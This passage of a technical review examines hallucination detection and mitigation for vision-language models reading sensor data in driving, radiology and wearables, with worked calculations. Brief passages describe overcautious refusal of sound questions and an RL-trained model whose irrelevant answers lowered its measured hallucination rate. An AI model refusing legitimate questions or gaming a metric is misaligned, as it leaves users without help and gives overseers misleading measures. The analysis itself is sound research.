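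The score's average AUROC was 0.85 across three models with 7 billion parameters and two sets of photographs, compared with 0.80 for the best earlier method, which measures attention to the image. Los Alamos National Laboratory, where some of the researchers work, suggested in its announcement, *Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026), that the score could eventually support reliability checks in medical imaging and remote sensing. The published experiments tested only whether objects named in general descriptions of photographs were really there.

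The explanation that hallucinating models rely too much on their own words is also uncertain. In the first layer, attention to the start marker, which contains nothing about the scene, detected hallucinations almost as well (0.835) as attention to the model's own words (0.848). One possible reason is that a word late in a description has more of the model's own text before it, which leaves less attention for everything else. If invented objects also tend to come late, the score would partly measure an object's position in the description. Comparing real and invented objects at the same position would test this.

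An attention-based hallucination score may miss errors that originate in sensor-derived text. In these experiments, more attention to the instructions was associated with fewer hallucinations. If a model copies "bicycle" from a faulty object list in its prompt, much of its attention may go to the prompt, so the score could be low even though the output is wrong.

### Disagreement among answers

A model that is guessing often gives different answers when asked again. Semantic entropy measures this variation in meaning and ignores differences in wording. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, asked GPT-4o each of 706 questions about medical images 15 times, with a setting that makes answers vary. The model then compared every pair of answers and grouped those with the same meaning. If p is the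 share of answers in a group, the entropy is

−Σ p log₁₀ p.

If all 15 diagnoses are identical, the entropy is 0. If 12 are "pneumonia" and three are "pleural effusion", it is 0.22. A split of ten, three and two gives 0.37, which is above 0.3, the stricter of the study's two limits, so the system would decline to answer.

With this limit, GPT-4o answered only 334 of the 706 questions, and its accuracy rose from 51.7 to 76.3 per cent. The filter stopped about 262 of 341 wrong answers, but also about 110 of 365 right ones. About 220 of the wrong answers it stopped were to hard questions about abnormalities and diagnoses. Of the 334 questions GPT-4o still answered, 294 were easier ones, such as which organ an image showed. It answered 11 of one dataset's 125 questions about abnormalities and got four right.

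Checking for consistency misses errors that the model repeats. GPT-4.1 passed the same filter on 31 of those abnormality questions but answered only three of them correctly.

### Ranking captions by consensus

Captions rarely match word for word, so software can't simply count votes. Long, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving*, compare captions as vectors instead. Three small VLMs each wrote ten captions for a street image. A separate language model turned each caption into a row of numbers, and the software stacked the 30 rows into a matrix M. It then split the matrix into two parts,

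M = R + E,

where R keeps the few main patterns that together account for at least 95 per cent of the variation (as measured by squared singular values), and E is what remains. The length of a caption's row in E is its hallucination score, and the system selects the caption with the lowest score.

On 300 images, the selected caption was free of hallucinations 87 per cent of the time, 19 per cent better than without selection. The method took 51 to 67 per cent less time than having the models debate their answers. The researchers used small models and shrank the images to provoke more errors, so the figures do not show how a good driving system would perform. GPT-4o labelled the hallucinations with help from the dataset's annotations.

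The method assumes that the consensus is right. If only one of 30 captions mentions a pedestrian behind a van, that useful caption may get the worst score. A mistake that one model repeats in all ten of its captions can also become one of the main patterns in R and barely appear in E. Because the system always selects a caption, it needs a separate threshold to report that none is reliable.

### When every model reads the same wrong text

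Agreement between sources is evidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question from the same object list, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of giving the answer the list implies. They will disagree in about 14 per cent of cases (1 − 0.95³) whether the list is right or wrong, so their disagreement does not help detect an error in the list. Asking one model 15 times has the same weakness.

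Wind and colleagues measured how often three models chose the same wrong option. In four trios without evidence, this happened on an average of 5.9 per cent of questions. The average error rate for all 34 models was 26.5 per cent. If three models each had that error rate and made errors independently, all three would be wrong on only 1.9 per cent of questions, whether or not they chose the same option. Some questions were hard, including one that all 34 models got wrong.

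When the models were given retrieved documents, they all received the same text. Under this condition, the majority vote of one trio (Llama-3.3-70B, Mistral-Large-3 and DeepSeek-R1) was wrong on 26 of the 200 questions. The vote was unanimous on 18 of those, so a doctor who took unanimity as confirmation would have been misled. The experiment did not plant false documents, so it doesn't measure how much the shared text contributed to the errors.

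### Checking each claim against the image

A second model can check a finished description without seeing the text that may have misled the first. *Seeing is Believing* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced VBackChecker, which receives the image and one sentence at a time. If it finds what the sentence describes, it outlines the matching pixels. Otherwise, it rejects the sentence and gives a reason. In one example, the sentence described one sign near a fence and another under a tree, and the checker's reason for rejecting it was that the second sign was near the tree, not under it.

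The researchers trained it on 300,000 correct descriptions and 500,000 with errors that other models had inserted. They tested it on 3,000 descriptions that 18 models had written and human annotators had checked, and report that it rivalled GPT-4o at detecting hallucinations. The outline also lets a person see quickly whether the checker has found a pedestrian or a post box.

Some claims have no image region to outline because they describe an absence ("the road is clear") or a cause ("the driver braked because of the rain"). A checker that relies on the same dark or dirty image may miss the same objects as the first model. For absences, comparing the claim with a separate radar or lidar reading is more promising than checking the camera image again.

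### Delay and access to the model

The detectors have very different requirements. The last column of the table is inferred from how each detector works, because none of these papers describes a test with a faulty object list.

| Detector | Needs | Extra work | Would it flag an object copied from a wrong list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Token probabilities, control of the image input | About double the computation | Probably |
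| Prelim Attention Score | Attention weights | Very little | Probably not |
| Semantic entropy | Answers only | 15 answers and 210 comparisons | Not if every answer follows the list |
| Caption ranking | Captions only | Many captions and a matrix calculation | Not if every caption follows the list |
| VBackChecker | The image and each sentence | A second model's check of each sentence | Probably |

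Companies that sell access to their models often return only the text of the answer, which rules out the Prelim Attention Score and usually SAFE. Semantic entropy works with any model, but Wienholt and colleagues put its cost at about 72 cents per question and its delay at about 6 seconds, with all the calls running in parallel. A radiologist can wait that long, but a car at 50 km/h travels 83 metres in that time, so in driving the method is useful only for reviewing recorded drives.

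Most of these methods miss omissions. SAFE, the Prelim Attention Score and VBackChecker all score words that the model has written, so they don't flag a pedestrian whom the description leaves out.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unsupported statements are rare. Suppose that 2 per cent of a system's statements are unsupported, and a detector flags 90 per cent of those (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95 per cent of the others (its specificity). Of 1,000 statements, 20 are unsupported and the detector flags 18 of them. It also flags 5 per cent of the 980 supported ones, which is 49. The share of alarms that are right is

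18 ÷ (18 + 49) ≈ 27 per cent.

A driving system that produces two statements a second would raise about 480 alarms an hour, about 350 of them false. Drivers would soon ignore them. Catching every unsupported statement would increase the share of correct alarms to only 29 per cent, while raising the specificity to 99 per cent would increase it to 65 per cent. A second detector with the same error rates could also check the 67 flagged statements. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 87 per cent of the remaining alarms will be correct, but the two together will miss four of the 20 unsupported statements instead of two.

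The published detectors are not this good. The Prelim Attention Score, for example, has an AUROC of 0.85. If scores for real and invented objects follow bell curves of equal width, this corresponds to a sensitivity of only about 43 per cent at 95 per cent specificity. If 2 per cent of statements were unsupported, about 15 per cent of alarms would then be correct.

Comparing a model's statements with the output of a separate perception module can work better. In the test of the driving model ORION, when its language model and the detectors disagreed about hazards, the language model was wrong 84 per cent of the time. This figure is high partly because the language model was wrong in 13 per cent of frames. If it had been wrong in only 2 per cent, and the comparison had kept the same sensitivity and specificity, the language model would have been wrong in about 41 per cent of disagreements.

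These calculations require error rates that nobody observes directly while the system runs. Reviewers can check every alarm, but the missed cases are among the statements that raised no alarm. The example above has 933 such statements, two of them unsupported, so a reviewer would have to check about 470 to find one miss. Sometimes the correct answer becomes known later, as when the next camera frames show the hidden pedestrian or a radiologist signs the final report. Engineers can use these cases to estimate the error rates, although they are not a random sample.

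### Stress tests before a system goes into use

Before deployment, engineers can create faults on purpose, so they know the right answer. In software testing, fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of altered inputs to find those that make it fail. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied fuzzing to vision-language models, starting from 2,170 questions about images. The software adds irrelevant text, false claims from supposed authorities or distracting backgrounds, which are meant to leave the right answer unchanged. It uses a fifth of the questions to search for the alterations that cause the most hallucinations. Rules, object detectors and language models are then used to check the answers.

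Fuzzing raised GPT-5.2's hallucination rate from 28.2 to 34.2 per cent and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 29.8 to 36.5 per cent. The automatic judge used to measure these rates matched human annotators' labels 74 per cent of the time. It flagged about 90 per cent of the answers that annotators considered hallucinations, but its reported scores imply that annotators agreed with only about 55 per cent of its flags. Fuzzing also made the average prompt about 17 times as long. Zhou and colleagues note that longer prompts often lead to longer answers, which this judge tends to penalise, so part of the increase in hallucination rates may come from the judge instead of the models.

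Engineers who work with sensor-derived text can avoid much of this uncertainty by making simple changes with known consequences. They can delete a pedestrian from a recorded object list, swap two patients' reports or shift a heart-rate log by five minutes, then count how often the detector raises an alarm. They should also run the detector on the unaltered recordings to measure its false alarms. This test measures the detector's sensitivity to the faults the engineers thought of, but not how often those faults will occur on the road or in a hospital.

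## Reducing unsupported conclusions

Engineers can try to prevent unsupported conclusions in the software that turns sensor data into text, in the model's training, while the model is answering, and between its answer and any action. The first matters most for preventing information loss, because no later fix can restore a detection that a filter has deleted.

### A better message about the pedestrian

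In the earlier example of a frame at dusk, a filter deleted a possible pedestrian with a score of 0.42, and the language model received the words "no pedestrian". The software could have written this instead:

> The front camera captured this frame at 18:42:07.3, 0.1 seconds ago. No pedestrian detection scored at or above the reporting threshold of 0.50. One candidate scored below it, at 0.42, and is a possible pedestrian about 18 metres ahead, by the right kerb. In test drives at dusk, 42 per cent of candidates with this score were pedestrians. The lens is clear and the whole road is in view.

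Including the threshold changes the claim from "nothing there" to "nothing above 0.50". The test result is necessary because a detector's score is not necessarily a probability. The capture time makes a frozen feed detectable if the time comes from the camera's clock and not from the program that writes the message. Naming the camera matters when a second message arrives, since two messages based on the same camera are not independent evidence. The last sentence distinguishes an empty road from a blocked view, but it requires a separate check of the lens.

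Software can't report every faint candidate, so it needs a second, lower threshold. If that threshold were 0.1, the software would report a candidate in 50 of the 1,000 frames in the earlier example, and the model could estimate a 42 per cent chance of a pedestrian in each of them instead of 4 per cent. If an emergency stop is worthwhile above 10 per cent, as in one of the earlier calculations, the new message would justify stopping in those 50 frames.

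Giving the language model the detector's score would not help with the 19 pedestrians in frames where the highest score was 0.02. Only a better detector or another sensor could find them. The language model could also ignore the score, misread it or invent a reason for the pedestrian's presence. Engineers can test whether the model ignores the score by lowering the score and the matching percentage in a recorded message and checking whether the plan changes.

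### Settling conflicts before the model reads the scene

The driving system in *Information Coordination as a Bridge* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to determine which detections from different sensors refer to the same object. The system is neuro-symbolic, meaning it combines neural networks with explicit rules. Four perception modules (camera, lidar, radar, and camera and lidar combined) each produce a list of objects. The software converts the objects' positions to a common map around the car, matches detections that are close together and compatible, and merges each group into one record.

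The software merges the sensors' outputs by weighting each sensor according to its strengths, past reliability, current confidence and agreement with the others. For example, if the camera has a weight of 0.7 and gives "van" a probability of 0.8, while lidar has a weight of 0.3 and gives it a probability of 0.3, the combined score is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65. If the best score is too low, or if a measurement is too far from the merged value, the software marks the record as ambiguous. Each record also lists the sensors that contributed to it.

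The researchers compared these rules with a plain merge, which keeps every detection, and with a language model that received all the detections and had to produce a single list.

| | Real objects found (%) | Listed objects that are real (%) | Conflicts resolved (%) | Invented objects per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain merge | 92.5 | 78.2 | 0.0 | – |
| Language model | 79.1 | 74.5 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
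| Fixed rules | 89.2 | 87.3 | 91.7 | 0.1 |

Of 1,000 real objects, the language model's list contained 134 fewer than the plain merge. This is strong evidence against asking a model of this kind to tidy up detections, although the test used open models without any training for the task. The fixed rules also had a cost, since their list contained 33 fewer objects than the plain merge. (The plain merge's 0.0 for conflicts follows from the definition, because it never chooses between reports.)

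Another result suggests that the rules lost more than this. Liu and colleagues report that the rules recovered 74.6 per cent of the objects missed by the main detector, compared with 36.5 per cent for the plain merge. If these percentages and those in the table cover the same objects, the rules must have dropped about 9 per cent of the objects that the main detector had found. The rules also recovered twice as many missed objects as the plain merge, which is puzzling because the plain merge keeps every detection. Perhaps the rules, in merging detections, moved some objects close enough to their true positions to count as recovered.

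Four text-only models answered questions about the scene using either the raw detections (about 1,000 tokens) or the merged summary (about 260 tokens). They were 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate with the summary, and the share of answers with unsupported objects or relations fell from 20–35 per cent to 5–10 per cent. Answers took 2.5 to 4.5 seconds instead of 4 to 7, which is still too slow for an emergency. Resolving the conflicts may not account for the whole improvement, because the summary was also shorter, better organised and accompanied by a short description.

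The full system adds a reasoning procedure in which the model must cite an object's record for every factual claim, then check its draft against the summary. On average over two sets of questions, 42.8 per cent of answers based on raw detections mentioned an object that was not in the scene summary. Conflict resolution alone reduced this to 18.6 per cent, the reasoning procedure alone to 16.9 per cent, and both together to 8.0 per cent. But this measure treats the summary as the truth, so an answer that correctly mentioned a pedestrian missing from the summary would count as an error.

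In one published example, a user asks at night whether a bicycle is overtaking on the right. The summary contains no bicycle, so the system lists bicycles as absent and advises against avoiding a "non-existent target". The evidence shows only that the sensors detected no bicycle. Under the system's rules, an object that only the camera detects gets no record unless another estimate supplies its position, so a real cyclist could be missing from the summary. Adding the threshold and the state of each sensor's view to the summary would make this mistake easier to avoid.

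### Keeping "white or gray"

Sometimes the evidence doesn't justify choosing one description. If one view of a car suggests white and another suggests grey, the evidence supports "the car is white or grey" but not either colour alone. *Remember with Confidence* (Zhang, Gorlo and Carlone, 2026) applies this principle to a robot's memory. Its system, UQ-DAAAM, stores descriptions of objects the robot has passed so that a language model can answer questions about them later.

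A vision-language model describes each object from three views. The software turns each description into a vector of length 1 and scores how widely the vectors spread, so a higher score means more disagreement. For two descriptions with cosine similarity c, the score is ln(1 − c²), ignoring an adjustment for the model's own confidence. This gives −1.66 for a similarity of 0.9 and −0.29 for 0.5. For objects with high scores, the system obtains up to two more views. GPT-5-mini then merges the descriptions under three rules: use only information that appears in at least one description, prefer the later views when they conflict with the first ones, and keep both alternatives when only the first views disagree.

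With these rules, the system answered 76.1 per cent of descriptive questions correctly. When GPT-5-mini merged the same descriptions without the rules, accuracy was 74.7 per cent, slightly below the 75.4 per cent achieved by keeping only the single best description. The extra views therefore gave no benefit when merged without the rules. These differences are small, and the main results measure accuracy rather than how often the descriptions contained invented details, so the effect of wording such as "white or gray" on hallucination is unknown.

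The extra views brought 92.3 per cent of the uncertain objects below the system's limit, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Three descriptions that each have a similarity of 0.5 to the others score ln(0.5) = −0.69, lower than two such descriptions, although they differ just as much. Unless the system corrects for the number of descriptions, adding one can lower the score without resolving anything. Descriptions from several views can also repeat the same mistake. The added computation was modest, as about a third of the objects needed extra views and the system still processed 13.5 frames a second on one graphics card.

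### Summaries in place of raw logs

A language model has fewer opportunities to misread a sensor log if ordinary software does the analysis first. *X-BCD* (Civitarese and Bettini, 2026) uses this approach to describe changes in the routines of 17 people with mild cognitive impairment. Its software reduces each day to features such as hours of deep sleep, finds dates when the pattern changes, and groups similar days into routines. It then uses fixed templates to report whether a routine continued, changed or disappeared. MedGemma, a medical language model with 27 billion parameters, puts each routine into words and explains the changes to clinicians.

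Civitarese and Bettini write that using summaries substantially reduces hallucinations, but they did not measure a hallucination rate or compare the summaries with raw logs. Clinicians checked a random selection of the explanations against charts of the sensor data and found that the charts supported every change described. This is encouraging evidence that the explanations are faithful to the data, but it doesn't show that they are faithful because of the summaries.

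An example in the paper shows that errors can remain. The model describes a typical night with 3.66 hours of light sleep, 1.77 of REM sleep and 4.34 of deep sleep. These add up to 9.77 hours, but the same description gives about 8 hours asleep and 8.75 hours in bed. The error may come from the model's conversion of seconds to hours or from the features it received. Either way, a few lines of code that check the sum could have caught it.

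The system also encourages unsupported conclusions by prompting the model to suggest what the changes might imply. In one case, the patient took fewer steps, and the model wrote that this might reflect a reduced ability to maintain habits. Civitarese and Bettini note that travel, the season or not wearing the watch can also produce such changes. A summary can make the facts more reliable without adding evidence for an explanation of them.

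### Training a model to notice conflicts

Changing the text does not help a model that can't tell when a question conflicts with an image. Zhang and colleagues, who defined the three types of modality conflict, compared three remedies on questions such as "What color is the ball?" about a picture with no ball. They generated 20,000 questions with false premises, had people check them, and kept 2,000 for testing.

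The first remedy was a prompt that told the model to check whether the image contained the information mentioned. The second was supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, which trains a model to reproduce reference answers. The third was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An answer earned +1 if another language model judged that it meant the same as the reference answer, and −1 otherwise. The reinforcement learning used only 1,000 examples because longer training made models collapse.

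| Hallucinated answers (%) | Before | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6 | 60.0 | 32.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 20.5 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 31.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6 | 84.7 | 52.3 | 29.8 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 57.2 |

(GPT-4o models judged these answers. The researchers also report ratings by Llama-3.3-70B, but that model had supplied the rewards during training.)

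Reinforcement learning worked best for all five models. The prompt made the smallest one considerably worse and barely affected GPT-4o, which hallucinated in 57 per cent of answers with and without it.

Hallucination rate alone is not enough to judge a model, because it can fall while the answers get worse. Reinforcement learning lowered InstructBLIP's hallucination rate, but the quality of its answers fell from 1.85 to 1.48 on a scale of 0 to 4. During training it began to write long, repetitive and irrelevant answers, which may contain fewer false claims because they don't address the question. Its scores on two general tests also fell by about three-quarters. Qwen2-VL-7B lost almost nothing on most such tests, so the side effects depend heavily on the model.

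All the training questions had false premises, so a model could have improved partly by learning to reject premises in general. The general tests partly check for this, but matching pairs of questions with true and false premises would be a better check. The training also relies on the image being correct. A driving model trained this way might learn to dismiss a correct radar distance because the camera shows only fog.

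Preference optimisation is another way to train a model, using pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer is preferred, such as "There is no ball in the image", and the other is rejected, such as "The ball is green". In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the penalty for each pair is

−ln σ(β × [ln(P(preferred) ÷ P₀(preferred)) − ln(P(rejected) ÷ P₀(rejected))]).

P is the probability that the model now assigns to an answer, P₀ is the probability it assigned before training, and σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant β controls how strongly training holds the model near its original behaviour. At the start, P equals P₀, so the penalty is 0.69. If training raises the preferred answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 and lowers the rejected answer's from 0.4 to 0.2, the penalty falls to 0.22 with β = 1.

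HalluVL-DPO (April 2026) applies direct preference optimization (DPO) to hallucinations in vision-language models. The method needs no judge during training, but the preference pairs determine what the model learns. If the preferred answer always denies that the object is there, the model may learn to deny real objects too. For sensor data, the pairs should include cases where the text is right and the image is misleading, and cases where the preferred answer is that the evidence is inconclusive.

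### Step-by-step reasoning

A model can also write out intermediate steps before it answers. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, found that such reasoning reduced medical hallucinations in 86.4 per cent of their comparisons. This figure doesn't measure how large the reductions were. In an earlier version of the paper, the gains for recent models were moderate but consistent, and many hallucinations remained.

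Other results suggest the opposite. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), seven models built for long reasoning hallucinated in 68.7 per cent of answers to medical questions, compared with 64.7 per cent for eight other models. The paper attributes the difference to reasoning that carries an early false premise through later steps. However, the two groups differ in much more than reasoning. According to the journal version, the 131 questions were ones on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had always hallucinated, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. Kim and colleagues compared the same models with and without step-by-step prompts, which is better evidence about the effect of reasoning.

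Reasoning seems more likely to do harm with images. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which better reasoning often came with more severe visual hallucinations. One plausible cause is that a long chain of reasoning drifts towards the language prior, because each new sentence gives the model more of its own text to continue from. In the SAFE experiments, words also depended less on the image later in a description. In the robot planning tests, when the scene did not fit the task, Gemini 2.5 Flash invented objects about twice as often with reasoning on as with it off.

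These findings are compatible if reasoning helps a model use facts it already has, but not obtain facts it has misread or never received. A medical question in text often contains the necessary symptoms, and intermediate steps can combine them. If the prompt contains "no pedestrian" by mistake, further steps only build on that error. The steps can also introduce new fabrications. *Enhancing Large Language Models for Improved Accuracy and Safety* reports that GPT-4, now long superseded, had a hallucination rate of 35.3 per cent in its reasoning, and that an add-on called Med-RISE reduced it to 22.5 per cent.

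Making the model return to the evidence as it reasons is therefore more promising. Wang and colleagues describe one method in which a model locates the relevant parts of an image step by step before it answers. The driving system by Liu and colleagues does something similar for text by requiring the model to cite an object's record for each claim. Both methods add delay. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, 300 tokens of reasoning take three seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres.

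Other remedies at this stage have more limited effects. Evidence-bounded prompts reduced overreach in explanations of personal sensor data, mostly in one of three models. Probe-guided correction caught more false premises, but it may have relied on the wording alone. Geometric Authority Calibration raised accuracy on motion data only to chance. SAFE can penalise words that don't depend on the image, but it needs about twice the computation.

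### Filtering the answer

A second model can remove unsupported statements after the first model has answered. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested such a filter on an AI agent that interviewed simulated patients and ordered tests. The agent invented 728 patient statements or measurements, an average of 3.4 per case. The filter, based on Llama 4, blocked 532 of them, or 73 per cent. The remaining 196 affected the diagnosis in 69.6 per cent of cases.

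A filter that works fairly well on single statements can thus fail in most cases. If it blocks each invention independently with a probability of 0.73, it will block all three inventions in a case only 39 per cent of the time (0.73³). Preventing inventions helped more. An adapted version of the agent produced 461 inventions, the filter blocked 367 of them, and the share of affected cases fell to 36.0 per cent.

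For a vehicle, the corresponding last step is turning a decision into movement. Commit2Drive made the planned path follow the stated decision much more closely, but this helps only if the decision is sound.

### When a model should decline

Abstention is reasonable when a wrong answer would do more harm than a delay. Let a correct answer be worth 1, let a wrong one cost c, and let handing the question to someone else cost h. If the model is right with probability p, it should answer when

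p − (1 − p) × c > −h, or p > (c − h) ÷ (1 + c).

Suppose a correct diagnosis scores 1, a wrong one scores −9, and referring the case to a radiologist scores −0.5. The model should then answer only when it is at least 85 per cent likely to be right. If the nearest radiologist is hours away and the delay lowers the score for referral to −4, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. The right level of caution for a model therefore depends on who is available to take over.

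Excessive refusal also has a measurable cost. The semantic entropy filter for medical images stopped about 262 of GPT-4o's wrong answers, but it also withheld about 110 right ones and left people with 372 questions. With h at 0.5, the filter is worthwhile if a wrong answer does a little more harm than a right one does good:

262 × c > 110 + 372 × 0.5, or c > 1.13.

That is easily true for a serious diagnosis, but the hospital still needs enough radiologists for the 372 questions. A system that often rejects sound questions, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in the film-clip experiments, also gives its users a reason to stop reading its warnings.

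Reasoning models may be particularly bad at abstaining. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which these models had more trouble declining unanswerable questions than other models did. It is therefore safer to have ordinary code trigger some refusals, for example when an image is missing, a reading is too old or two reliable sensors disagree. The driving system by Liu and colleagues takes a weaker approach. If its answer still fails the consistency check after several revisions, the system halves the stated confidence and adds a warning, but returns the answer anyway. The warning affects how the car drives only if the planner treats it as a reason to slow down.

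### Handing over to a person or a simpler controller

A person who takes over from the model needs the evidence and the reason for the handover. A radiologist should receive the image, the date of each earlier report and a note that the image and text conflict. The program can withhold the model's proposed diagnosis until the radiologist has read the image, since inaccurate advice misleads doctors too. With a wearable, the program can often ask the wearer a specific question, such as whether they were walking at 2.05 pm.

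This doesn't work in an emergency on the road. If a driver needs five seconds to look up and understand the situation, a car at 50 km/h travels 69 metres in that time. The car therefore needs a simpler controller that can act at once, without deciding what the object is.

One possible rule is to drive no faster than the speed at which the car can stop within the distance it has confirmed to be clear. If the controller takes 0.5 seconds to respond and the brakes slow the car by 6 metres per second every second, the stopping distance at speed v is

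0.5 × v + v² ÷ 12.

At 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), this distance is 23 metres. The possible pedestrian at dusk is 18 metres away, and the rule allows that distance only at speeds up to 12 metres per second (43 km/h). The controller would start to brake immediately, and the planner could decide whether to stop fully as more frames arrived.

Such a controller will sometimes slow down for a shadow, and a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a collision. If it receives the same filtered object list as the language model, it will also miss any obstacle the filter removed, so it should take distances directly from radar or lidar.
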